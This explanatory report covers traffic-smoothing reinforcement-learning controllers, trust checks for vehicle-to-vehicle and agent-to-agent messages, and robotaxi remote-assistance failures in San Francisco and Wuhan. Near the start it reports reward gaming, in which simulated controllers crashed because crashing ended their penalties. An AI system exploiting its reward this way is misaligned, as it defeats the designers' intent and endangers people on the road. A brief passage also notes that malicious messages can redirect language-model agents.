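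Jang and colleagues developed two kinds of learned controller for the lower layer. The first sets the car's acceleration directly, which allows fine control, but only a few of the available cars accepted such commands. The second adjusts the maximum speed and the gap, the two settings a driver can change on the factory cruise control. It has less control over the car, but it kept Nissan's safety functions and could run on nearly 100 vehicles. The team used this second kind in the test, with one neural network for speeds below 60 mph and another for speeds above.

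The team trained the controllers by reinforcement learning and had trouble finding a suitable reward. At first they penalized only the automated car's fuel use and harsh acceleration. In simulation, cars crashed because crashing ended the penalties. A second version added a bonus for every step, but the crashes continued and most controllers made fuel economy worse. When the automated car did save fuel, the total fuel use of the traffic did not fall.

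The third version counted the fuel of the automated car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. The crashes stopped, and average miles per gallon rose by 20% for the whole group and by 27% for the automated car. The researchers also lengthened the training horizon and gave the controller a memory of the leader's speeds, so the new reward may not deserve all the credit. In the final version, the reward at each step was

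r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − (c₃/n) ΣEᵢ − c₄g

where a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v* the planner's target. Eᵢ is the rate at which vehicle i burns fuel, and the sum covers the automated car and the human drivers behind it. The last term, g, is 1 if the gap is outside its permitted range and 0 otherwise. Without some limit on gaps, the best way to save fuel would be to stop.

### Savings in simulation

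Before the test, the researchers evaluated the controller in a simulator where one in 25 cars was automated. The simulated cars followed a leader that replayed a recorded drive on Interstate 24. The fuel savings below are calculated from the miles per gallon that Jang and colleagues list. The two values for the shockwave scenario come from two versions of the speed planner.

| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon without control | With the deployed controller | Fuel saved |
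|---|---|---|---|
| Shockwave | 37.9 | 46.0 or 49.2 | 17% or 23% |
| Bottleneck | 33.6 | 34.6 | 3% |
| Free flow | 36.9 | 36.8 | none |

The often-quoted savings of around 20% therefore apply to traffic with strong waves. In another simulated run, based on a congested drive on the same motorway, miles per gallon rose by 9%. The results also depend on the model of human driving. The researchers chose settings that make its drivers amplify waves, because otherwise there would have been no waves to smooth, but real drivers may amplify them more or less than the model's drivers do.

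The simulations also suggest that most of the energy savings can remain when cars lose their connection to the planner. The team built one controller that used live data about the traffic ahead, and trained another to imitate it using only the car's own sensors. Across ten scenarios, the first saved 16.6% of energy on average and the second saved 14.5%. The road test did not include the second controller.

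### What the road data show

Bad weather and server problems disrupted the week on the road. On Monday, more than 80 cars ran Nissan's standard cruise control. Bad weather prevented the main deployment on Tuesday. The learned controller ran on more than 80 cars on Wednesday and Thursday, but the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran without a reported fault.

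Jang and colleagues say they cannot know how much fuel the traffic would have used without the controlled cars, because traffic differs too much from day to day for a simple comparison. Instead, they sorted the data from Wednesday to Friday by each vehicle's distance behind the nearest active test car. Vehicles close behind a test car had less variable speeds and burned fuel at a lower rate than vehicles further back. On Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 10.23 within 300 metres of a test car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres.

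Smoothing would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Vehicles near the test cars were also slower on average, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second without using less per mile. The test cars may also have been in parts of the traffic that differed for other reasons. In addition, the team did not measure fuel use but calculated it from speeds and accelerations using energy models, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) states that the project's results rely heavily on the accuracy of those models.

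Some later accounts make stronger claims. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page states that the experiment showed lower fuel consumption for all vehicles in the traffic. A researcher's page on the speed planner, *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, reports an 8% fall in traffic density, although density also falls when fewer people drive. Ji and colleagues, some of whom worked on CIRCLES, credit the learned controllers with 12–16% lower carbon dioxide emissions on field data. The 2024 paper contains no such figure for the road test, and its warning about the missing comparison still applies. The test is evidence that the cars probably smoothed the traffic close behind them, but it does not establish what percentage of fuel was saved.

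Ji and colleagues' analysis, published in March 2026, estimates how much smoother driving could cut emissions on the same motorway. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from speeds measured in morning traffic over nine weeks of 2024, then calculated a smoother version of each. The smoother trip had to start and finish at the same times and places, never overtake the original, and never fall more than a set distance behind it. With that distance set at 0.1 miles (160 metres), a passenger car's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 10–14%, depending on the lane. Trucks' emissions fell by more, about 26–32%, because heavy vehicles waste more energy when they brake and accelerate.

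These are potential savings, because the calculation uses data from the whole trip, while a real controller has to predict what comes next. Daily averages ranged from about 2.5% to 17.5%. Savings were lowest on a day with a multi-lane closure, when the slowdowns were too long and deep to smooth with a reasonable gap. The method works better on waves that are still small.

### How other drivers respond

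A car needs room ahead to hold a steady speed through a traffic wave. If the car ahead alternates between 30 seconds at 20 metres per second and 30 seconds at 10, a follower holding a constant 15 falls 150 metres further behind in the fast half and catches up in the slow half. Other drivers may move into a gap that large. Ji and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which drivers cut into the gaps and impatient drivers behind followed too closely.

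A driver who cuts in takes some of the room the automated car needs for the next slowdown. The automated car then has to drop back again, which can disturb the traffic behind it. If it keeps a two-second gap, each cut-in also delays its passengers by about two seconds. Smaller gaps avoid some of these problems but moderately reduce the potential saving. With the gap limited to 0.02 miles (32 metres), the potential saving for passenger cars was still 6–11%.

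*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes that connected cars should also respond to the vehicles behind them, and argues that this would make the drivers of those vehicles less likely to overtake. This is plausible, but the paper analyzes a single lane, where nobody can overtake. The CIRCLES simulator included lane changes, but only as disturbances the controller had to withstand, with no learned conventions between the automated cars and human drivers.

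### How many automated cars are enough

The ring experiments needed about 5% of the cars to be automated, and Vanderbilt's project page gives the same share for the Nashville test. That figure can only apply to part of the traffic at the busiest times, because Jang and colleagues report that the test cars accounted for about 1% of the data points collected over the whole week in both directions.

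A rough calculation shows why no single share of automated cars is enough everywhere. If one car in twenty is automated and each human driver has a gain of 1.1, the 19 human drivers between two automated cars multiply a disturbance by about 6.1. The automated car would need a gain of 0.16 to cancel that growth, which takes a large gap. If one car in ten is automated, the nine human drivers multiply the disturbance by about 2.4, and a gain of 0.42 is enough. These numbers are only a guide, because real gains vary with the driver and the frequency, and a wave stops growing once cars have come to a halt. The calculation also assumes the automated cars damp waves. Cars with string-unstable cruise control add to the growth, and a larger share of them could make the waves worse.

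## How agents check what other agents tell them

The radio messages in a platoon describe the sending car's own motion. Cars and roadside units can also share what their sensors detect around them, which engineers call cooperative perception. A van parked near a crossing may hide a pedestrian from an approaching car, while a sensor on a lamp post across the street has a clear view. If the lamp post transmits the pedestrian's position, the car can slow down before its own sensors can detect the pedestrian. But the car then relies on information it cannot check itself, which may be late, mistaken or deliberately false.

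### Raw data, features or object lists

The sender can transmit raw data, such as camera images or the cloud of points from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. It can also run the first stages of its neural network and send the resulting grid of numbers, called features, which the receiver's network merges with its own. Or it can finish the processing and send a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds.

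Object lists need by far the least bandwidth. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) reports that, at five frames per second, one system that shares dense features uses up to 200,000 kilobytes per second, while a list of object attributes uses less than 141. Lists also make it easier for cars from different makers to work together. *SimBEV2X* (2026) points out that feature sharing assumes every participant extracts features with the same network, and that accuracy drops sharply when they don't. Rival manufacturers would have to agree on a network and probably update it together, whereas object lists only need a common format. *HyDRA* (2026) combines the two methods by merging features from compatible cars and then adding object lists from the rest.

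A list of detected objects leaves out weak evidence. If two lidars each catch a few points from the same pedestrian, neither may report a person, although the combined points would have been enough to detect one. Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in *CoInfra*, using eight roadside units around a roundabout in Waterloo, Canada. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer that don't exist. For pedestrians and cyclists at the crossings, pooling the lidar points before detection scored 72, and merging each unit's detections scored 32.

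Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *UrbanIng-V2X*, tested all the options on recordings from a junction in Ingolstadt, Germany, that the systems had not seen in training. Two cars and sensors on roadside poles supplied the data. A detection counted only if the detected box and the true box overlapped by at least half of the total area they covered together.

| What the partners share | Score, all types of road user | Score, pedestrians |
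|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3 | 0.7 |
| Raw lidar points | 22.8 | 3.5 |
| Features (best of five methods) | 25.5 | 4.6 |
| Object lists | 11.1 | 0.8 |

Sharing object lists scored worse overall than sharing nothing. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of matching one agent's list with another's. If the receiver fails to recognize that two reports describe the same car, it counts the car twice. All the scores are low, partly because the junction was unfamiliar. One of the feature-sharing methods averaged 38.2 when its training included the same junctions and 24.2 when it did not.

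### What the radio link costs

When a method needs more data than the radio can carry, the data arrives late. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) recorded three cars and a roadside unit at junctions, motorway ramps and car parks, and measured the performance of their V2X radios at the same time. They scored six methods twice, first with unlimited bandwidth and then with the measured radio link.

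With all three partners sharing data, a method called V2VNet scored 75 with unlimited bandwidth but 23 over the real link, about the same as a car on its own (18 to 24). It had to send 30 megabytes per frame, which would have taken 107 seconds. It scored higher over the link, 33, with the roadside unit as its only partner, because extra partners competed for the same radio channel. CoSDH, which selects the most useful regions to send, needed 0.18 megabytes, and its score fell only from 73 with unlimited bandwidth to 61 over the link. Its data still took 0.9 seconds to arrive, which Wu and colleagues consider too slow for safety-critical reactions.

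The Waterloo units used a commercial 5G network instead. Object lists of one or two kilobytes took 24 milliseconds on average to arrive, and none were lost. Lidar points cropped to 30–40 kilobytes took 44 milliseconds, also without losses. Pairs of compressed camera images took 2.2 seconds, and 64% never arrived. Cropped lidar data may therefore be a good compromise between object lists and full raw data, but Ning and colleagues have not yet tested it in a live system.

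A car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 3 metres in 200 milliseconds, so a message that old places it 3 metres behind its true position. If the car is 4.5 metres long, the reported and true boxes share 1.5 of the 7.5 metres they cover together, an overlap of 20%. A perfect but late detection would therefore count as a miss in the Ingolstadt test.

The receiver can correct for this if the message includes the car's speed and a reliable time stamp. It multiplies the speed by the message's age and moves the car's reported position forward by that distance. The correction works well if the car keeps a steady speed. If the car starts braking at 5 metres per second squared just as it sends the message, the corrected position is wrong by 10 centimetres after 200 milliseconds and by 2 metres after 0.9 seconds. The system in Waterloo corrects late reports this way and gives them less weight.

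Ning and colleagues also tested how much roadside sensors could add to the view of an automated shuttle in the roundabout. They counted at least 30 lidar points on a vehicle, or 10 on a person, as enough. In 46% of the recorded frames, the shuttle's own lidar had enough points on every relevant vehicle about to enter, and adding the roadside data raised that share to 100%. For people waiting to cross, the share rose from 33% to 86%. Detection software might still miss some of what the sensors could see, and the shuttle runs all took place in clear weather.

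### How V2X certificates work

Before acting on a message, the receiver needs to know that it came from a legitimate sender. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the American design:

1. During set-up, an enrollment authority gives the car's radio unit a long-term certificate, which works like a passport.
2. The unit uses this certificate to obtain a supply of short-term certificates that do not identify the car or its owner. At least 20 are valid in any given week.
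3. Up to ten times a second, the car broadcasts its position, speed and recent path. It signs each message with a secret key, and the short-term certificate contains the matching public key.
4. The receiver uses the public key to check the signature. It then follows the chain of certificates up to a root authority it already trusts, and checks that the sender is not on the list of revoked devices.
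5. If a car detects suspicious messages, it can report them to a misbehavior authority. The authority can add the sender to the revocation list and cut off its supply of new certificates.

The short-term certificates protect drivers' privacy. A car can switch certificates every few minutes, which makes it hard to follow from place to place, and different organizations run different parts of the system so that none can track a car alone. An earlier version used a new certificate for every five minutes of the year, or 105,120 certificates, which were too expensive to store. The current version uses 20 a week, or 1,040 a year. But because all 20 are valid at once, someone who compromises a single unit can make it look like many cars. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes a similar European system, which uses "authorization tickets" in place of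 the American short-term certificates.

A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of a certified key and that nobody has altered it since. *Mode 0* (2026), a proposal for urgent V2X safety messages, also requires the message to be fresh, because a replayed recording of a genuine message still has a valid signature. The sender must also have the authority to issue that kind of message in that area.

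A message can meet all these requirements and still be false. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a car with valid certificates but tampered sensors, whose false position or hazard reports pass every cryptographic check. A faulty satellite receiver in a car that nobody has tampered with would cause the same problem.

Authentication works well against outsiders. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes a stress test of a protocol for aerial vehicles. In one scenario with forged messages, the system rejected all 166,744 invalid messages when authentication was on and accepted 163,874 when it was off. However, *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) warns that cryptography alone cannot stop insiders, who are authorized users of the network.

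### Checking whether a message is true

Some false messages are physically implausible. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes two tests of a sender's claimed position. The receiver drops the message if the claimed position is too far away for the sender's radio signal to have reached the receiver, or if it doesn't fit the distance estimated from the signal. In the second test, if the estimated distance is 100 metres and the receiver allows an error of 40%, it would accept a claimed distance of 130 metres but not 180.

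Distance estimates are noisy, so honest senders sometimes fail the test. The researchers first tried lowering a sender's trust score after each failure, but this reduced trust in honest cars, so they chose to drop the message and leave the score unchanged. The test also can't check forwarded messages, because the receiver has no signal from the original sender.

A car can also compare a message with its own sensor data. If the message reports a stopped lorry 20 metres ahead and the lidar shows an empty road, the car has good reason to reject it. This doesn't help with the pedestrian behind the van, because the lidar would show no one there whether or not the message was true. Messages about things the car can't sense for itself add the most information, but they are also the hardest to check.

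A second observer can help confirm a report. In the Waterloo data, at least two roadside units could observe about 73% of the objects, and only one could observe the rest. The observers also need to be independent, because two agreeing messages with different certificates may come from the same compromised car. A match between a car and a roadside unit is therefore better evidence than a match between two unknown cars.

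Reputation systems score each sender, raising the score when other evidence confirms its reports and lowering it when other evidence contradicts them. They have to allow for honest mistakes. *IPEK* (2026) assumes that honest vehicles sometimes misperceive events, and more often when the events are further away. It also assumes that each vehicle uses a unique identity in its messages. This conflicts with short-term certificates, which are meant to stop other road users from linking a car's messages over time. A city that wants both privacy and reputation scores would need a trusted body that can link the certificates without revealing the car, or would have to accept scores that last only a few minutes.

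In simulation, combining such checks can reduce errors. *CATS* (2025) tested a message filter in simulated traffic in Berlin and Boston. In one example, 2.5% of vehicles had bad sensors and another 2.5% were attackers. The filter missed 257 times fewer bad messages than one version of a reputation system, but it wrongly dropped three times as many good messages as another version tuned to avoid that error. The filter's error rates can't be worked out from these ratios alone, since a 257-fold improvement could mean a drop from 51.4% to 0.2% or from 2.57% to 0.01%.

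A filter's false alarms matter as well as its misses, because most messages are honest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 messages are false, and a filter catches 95% of them but also drops 5% of the honest ones. It will drop 475 of each, so half of the senders it flags will have done nothing wrong. A misbehavior authority that revoked certificates after a single report would soon exclude honest drivers.

Real attack data is also scarce. According to *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), VeReMi, a public dataset for comparing detectors, consists of simulated logs with five types of false position. Researchers run their detectors on the recorded messages afterwards, so the results do not show whether a car would have braked or swerved before the detector raised an alarm.

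### Messages between language-model agents

Language-model agents have the same problem with text. Two protocols give their messages a common format. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server lists its tools and describes what each one does and what inputs it needs. The agent sends a request and gets a result. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a "card" with its skills, address and required login method. Other agents can then send it tasks and receive progress updates and finished work.

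Both protocols can restrict access to logged-in users, but neither checks that an agent has the skills listed on its card or that a result is correct. An agent identifier adds a link to the organization responsible for the agent, and can include details such as its software version. If the identifier comes with a signature, other agents can verify it, and anyone harmed by the agent knows whom to contact. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps in the infrastructure needed to control groups of agents.

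Suppose a pharmacy's agent asks a clinic's agent for a patient's full medication list, and adds that the patient has consented. A valid identifier can show that the request came from the pharmacy, but not that the patient consented or that the pharmacy is entitled to the full list. The clinic's agent needs to look up the consent in a record that the pharmacy cannot edit. Ordinary access-control software, outside the language model, should then decide which data to release.

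Checking messages between language-model agents is harder than checking a car's position, for two reasons. First, no radio signal or lidar reading can test a statement such as "the patient has consented". Second, a language model receives other agents' messages as text, the same form as its instructions, so a malicious message can change what the agent does as well as give it false information. Honest errors can also spread through a team of agents in these messages.

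In the story about the bullied teenager, Ko and Jin distinguish between vetting new members of a group and verifying what they report. The bed and the lamp vote to admit the loudspeaker because it can hear and they can't, but for the same reason they can't check its reports. In a variation, the hacked loudspeaker raises false alarms until the group learns to ignore audio evidence and then misses a real crisis. An attacker can also exploit a reputation system, then, by discrediting a whole type of evidence.

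### Ways to establish trust

Agents can use signatures, reputation scores and deposits, among other things, to decide whether to rely on one another. These options exist for both cars and language-model agents, though deposits make more sense for agents that buy and sell.

| Basis for trust | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Shows who sent the message and who vouches for the sender | An authorized sender can still be wrong or dishonest |
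| Evidence | Tests the claim itself | Takes time, and sometimes only the sender has access to the facts |
| Track record | Shows how often earlier claims were right | An agent can behave well until a large fraud pays, or start again under a new identity |
| Deposit | Gives the sender something to lose | Works only if someone can detect and prove a false claim |
| Limited permissions | Caps the harm a false message can do | Also limits what an honest agent can do |

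An agent's deposit has to be large if its false claims are unlikely to be detected. If a false claim earns the agent $50 and carries a 10% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit must be more than $500 to make lying unprofitable on average. If honest agents also have a 1% chance of losing a deposit of about $500 by mistake, each claim costs them about $5 on average. Fewer false alarms would lower this cost, and so would better detection, because it allows smaller deposits.

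Limited permissions are the only option in the table that works even if nobody detects the false message. A booking agent that can read free appointment times but not medical records can't leak the records, however convincing the request. The American V2X design relied on the same principle. Brecht and colleagues assumed that messages from other cars could trigger a warning to the driver but could not control the car. On that assumption, the project's risk assessment found no direct danger to life from attacks on the certificate system. The main risk it identified was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false warnings.

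An automated car that brakes because of a message alone no longer has that protection. Its designers could let an unconfirmed message slow the car gently, and reserve hard braking for hazards that its own sensors or an independent source confirm. A false message would then cause a short delay instead of an emergency stop in traffic. But the car would also brake less hard when the lamp post correctly warns of a pedestrian whom nothing else can detect.

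## Robotaxi fleets and the people who help them remotely

A robotaxi steers and brakes by itself, but its company's central program sends it to its next passenger, and a person in an office can advise it when its software cannot decide how to proceed. These links let a company run thousands of cars with few staff, but they also allow a single fault, or unusual conditions one evening, to stop much of a fleet at once.

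### How a fleet assigns cars to trips

A dispatch program acts as the fleet's orchestrator. It collects ride requests, chooses a car for each and sends that car the pickup point and destination. Under the simplest rule, the program sends each passenger the nearest free car as the request comes in, but this can leave the next passenger with a long wait. Suppose two passengers request rides within seconds of each other. Car A is 2 minutes from the first passenger and 4 from the second, while car B is 3 minutes from the first and 12 from the second. Under this rule, A goes to the first passenger and B to the second, for a total wait of 14 minutes. Swapping the cars cuts the total to 7 minutes.

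The program can find the better pairing by collecting requests for a few seconds and then minimizing the total pickup time. Ten cars and ten passengers can be paired in 10! (3,628,800) ways, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The program also has to move empty cars toward places where it predicts demand and send cars to charge before their batteries run low.

A simple version of this calculation treats travel times as fixed, which is reasonable for a few cars but not for fifty heading for the same stadium exit, because they slow one another down. To limit this congestion, the company can cap the number of cars in an area or draw a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that its cars may not cross.

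### How a car gets advice from a person

Remote assistance is advice that a person at a distance gives to an automated vehicle, which keeps control of the driving. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The car meets a situation in which it cannot proceed or is unsure how to, such as a lane closure with confusing cones.
2. It sends a request to a remote helper, along with images or other data from the scene.
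3. The helper answers the car's question, approves a manoeuvre or suggests a different one.
4. The car's software weighs the advice against what its own sensors detect, and uses it or rejects it.

Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote helpers respond to requests and do not watch any car continuously. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The American staff include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

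Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A request to the Philippines and the reply therefore spend about half a second in transit. That delay matters little when a car is waiting at a junction, and the helper probably needs several seconds to understand the scene.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote helpers. The table lists the delays given in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A dash means the report gives no figure.

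| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | — | — |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | — |
| Nuro | 200 ms | — |
| Tesla | — | — |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the U.S., 250 ms abroad | — |
| Zoox | — | 333 ms |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a delay limit for remote advice. The distinction between driving and advising matters most for Tesla, whose helpers can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo was the only company with helpers overseas, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one.

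None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars request help. According to Waymo's own figures, it has 70 helpers on duty at any time, who together work about 706,000 minutes a week, and its fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week. Helpers can therefore spend at most about 1.8 minutes on an average ride, and they may spend far less because they also wait for requests.

All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. A car can reject wrong advice only if it can detect the error, and cars often request help because they cannot assess the situation themselves.

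### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

An invented example shows how quickly a team of helpers can fall behind. Suppose 20 helpers take one minute per request on average, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. Requests arrive independently at random, the time each one takes also varies at random, and helpers answer them in order of arrival. In the standard queueing model, the mean wait in minutes is

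W = C / (20 − λ)

where λ is the number of requests per minute and C is the chance that a new request finds every helper busy.

| Requests per minute | Chance that all helpers are busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 55% | about 17 seconds |
| 19 | 76% | about 45 seconds |
| 25 | soon close to 100% | grows for as long as the surge lasts |

An increase from 18 to 19 requests a minute makes the wait more than two and a half times as long. At 25 requests a minute, the helpers never catch up, so the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by 5 requests a minute and reaches 300 after an hour, at which point a new request waits 15 minutes. If demand then falls back to 18 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 2 a minute and takes another two and a half hours to clear.

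A company can staff for the average number of requests when cars run into trouble independently. At 18 requests a minute, random variation rarely pushes the number above 30, and a short peak clears quickly. In a blackout, every car has the same trouble at once. If 800 cars send a request in the same minute, the last one waits about 40 minutes. The company would need 800 helpers to answer them all within a minute or so, and almost all of those helpers would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

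Preventing the requests is far more efficient. If the cars could resolve nine out of ten cases themselves, the 20 helpers would face 80 requests and clear them in four minutes. The model also leaves out blocked traffic, which makes real surges worse. A car waiting in a junction blocks other cars, and some of those then need help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across the city. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The cars treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but they sometimes ask a helper to confirm that it is safe to go.

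Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage also led cars to send many confirmation requests at once. The helpers fell behind, and cars stood still in junctions and traffic lanes until they received an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had kept them as the fleet grew.

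Waymo gave San Francisco data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, as Frances Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some accounts reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo's local fleet had little more than half that many cars, so the number almost certainly counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once.

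*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) includes text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that give some of the timeline. At 4 p.m. Waymo told reporters it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote that a Waymo car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and told its cars to pull over so it could return them to their depots in waves. The mayor apparently did not learn of the pause immediately. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that the locations he had reported were clear and that all cars were parked or on their way back.

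At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, and Waymo counts 62. First responders moved two cars themselves.

Waymo's emergency phone line was also overloaded. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The dispatchers were also handling a 40% rise in 911 calls that day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

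In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered whether the blackout had cut the stalled cars' wireless links or the cars had rejected the helpers' advice. He also suspected that requests were poorly sorted and assigned, which can lengthen delays beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause. Waymo's account points to the backlog. However, the company declined to tell a city hearing in March 2026 how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the delay came from too few helpers and how much from the order in which they answered requests.

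The order in which helpers answer requests matters because some robotaxis were blocking others. If three Waymo cars are in a line and the one at the back sent its request first, a helper who answers requests in order of arrival starts with that car, which cannot move until the two in front have gone. Starting at the front would be better, but the request system would then have to know which cars are blocking which. Smith doubts that this is easy for a system that handles each car separately.

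Waymo has since added a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark junctions without contacting a helper. It also told the hearing that it had introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first, trained its hotline staff and improved staffing for major incidents, but it gave no staff numbers. The fleet-wide message is probably the most important change, because it prevents requests that no realistic number of helpers could answer in time. But it also removes a helper's check when traffic is unusually confused. The 7,000 crossings suggest the cars can usually manage, although Waymo hasn't published how many of them followed a helper's confirmation.

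### The Wuhan outage

The fault in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 seems to have been in the robotaxi service itself, whereas in San Francisco the city's equipment had failed. Cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on main roads and elevated highways, and police began to receive calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so roughly a tenth of the fleet stopped.

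Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars. The doors opened normally, yet some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. One of them, Lu Guanggu, described his trip to the Jiemian reporter Wang Zhen for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). His car stopped on an elevated ring road, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded voice blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after someone responded to the emergency button, and the trip, which should have taken 20 minutes, took almost two hours.

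The only official explanation is a preliminary finding of "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a broken link between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, presents the lost link as fact but names no source. A lost link fits what passengers heard, but a faulty software update or a wrong command from the centre could also stop many cars at once. Neither Baidu nor the government had published a cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partially returned.

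If the link did fail, extra helpers would have made little difference, because the cars could not have contacted them. A message to the whole fleet, Waymo's main remedy for blackouts, would not have reached the cars either. The cars would have needed a way to get off the road on their own.

### The Fourth of July jam

On 4 July 2026 more than 100,000 people watched a fireworks show on San Francisco's waterfront. When they left, Waymo's cars blocked junctions and delayed some people for over three hours, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that dozens of the cars stalled and several ran out of charge. More than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. One car drove over a lit firework and caught fire, but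 nobody was hurt.

Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. That is plausible, but the company knew the date and place of the event in advance, and better dispatch might have prevented much of the trouble. A car with an hour of charge left can finish a 20-minute trip, but it may not last through a three-hour jam, because its computers and sensors use power while it stands still. A dispatch program that assumes normal traffic will send it anyway. The program could instead require a larger battery reserve near big events and limit how many cars enter the area. San Francisco now uses geofences to keep Waymo's cars out of large events, according to GSMinfo.

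### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's figures for ordinary driving are much better. The company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver over 220 million miles up to March 2026, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026). For San Francisco, it claims 88% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse. These are the company's own calculations, and their accuracy depends on how well it matches its cars with people driving on similar roads.

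The crash figures also leave out most of the harm in the incidents above. A 40-minute delay to an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi, for example, isn't counted as a crash. The 220 million miles are weak evidence about emergencies, because they include a huge number of chances for a car to hit something but very few citywide blackouts. A fleet can therefore have an excellent crash record before it faces its first serious emergency.

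*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation had similarly mixed findings: robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving but cause new problems for emergency services and city agencies. Some of these problems are routine. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo cars, and that Missy Cummings of George Mason University says such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

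### How regulators responded

In California, state agencies have most of the authority over robotaxis, and cities have little. After the blackout, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission both looked into Waymo's performance, and the DMV was already writing rules for remote drivers, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, has required companies to connect first responders who call their emergency phone lines to a person within 30 seconds. After the fireworks, Lurie called on regulators to consider whether robotaxis work reliably in extraordinary conditions as well as ordinary ones.

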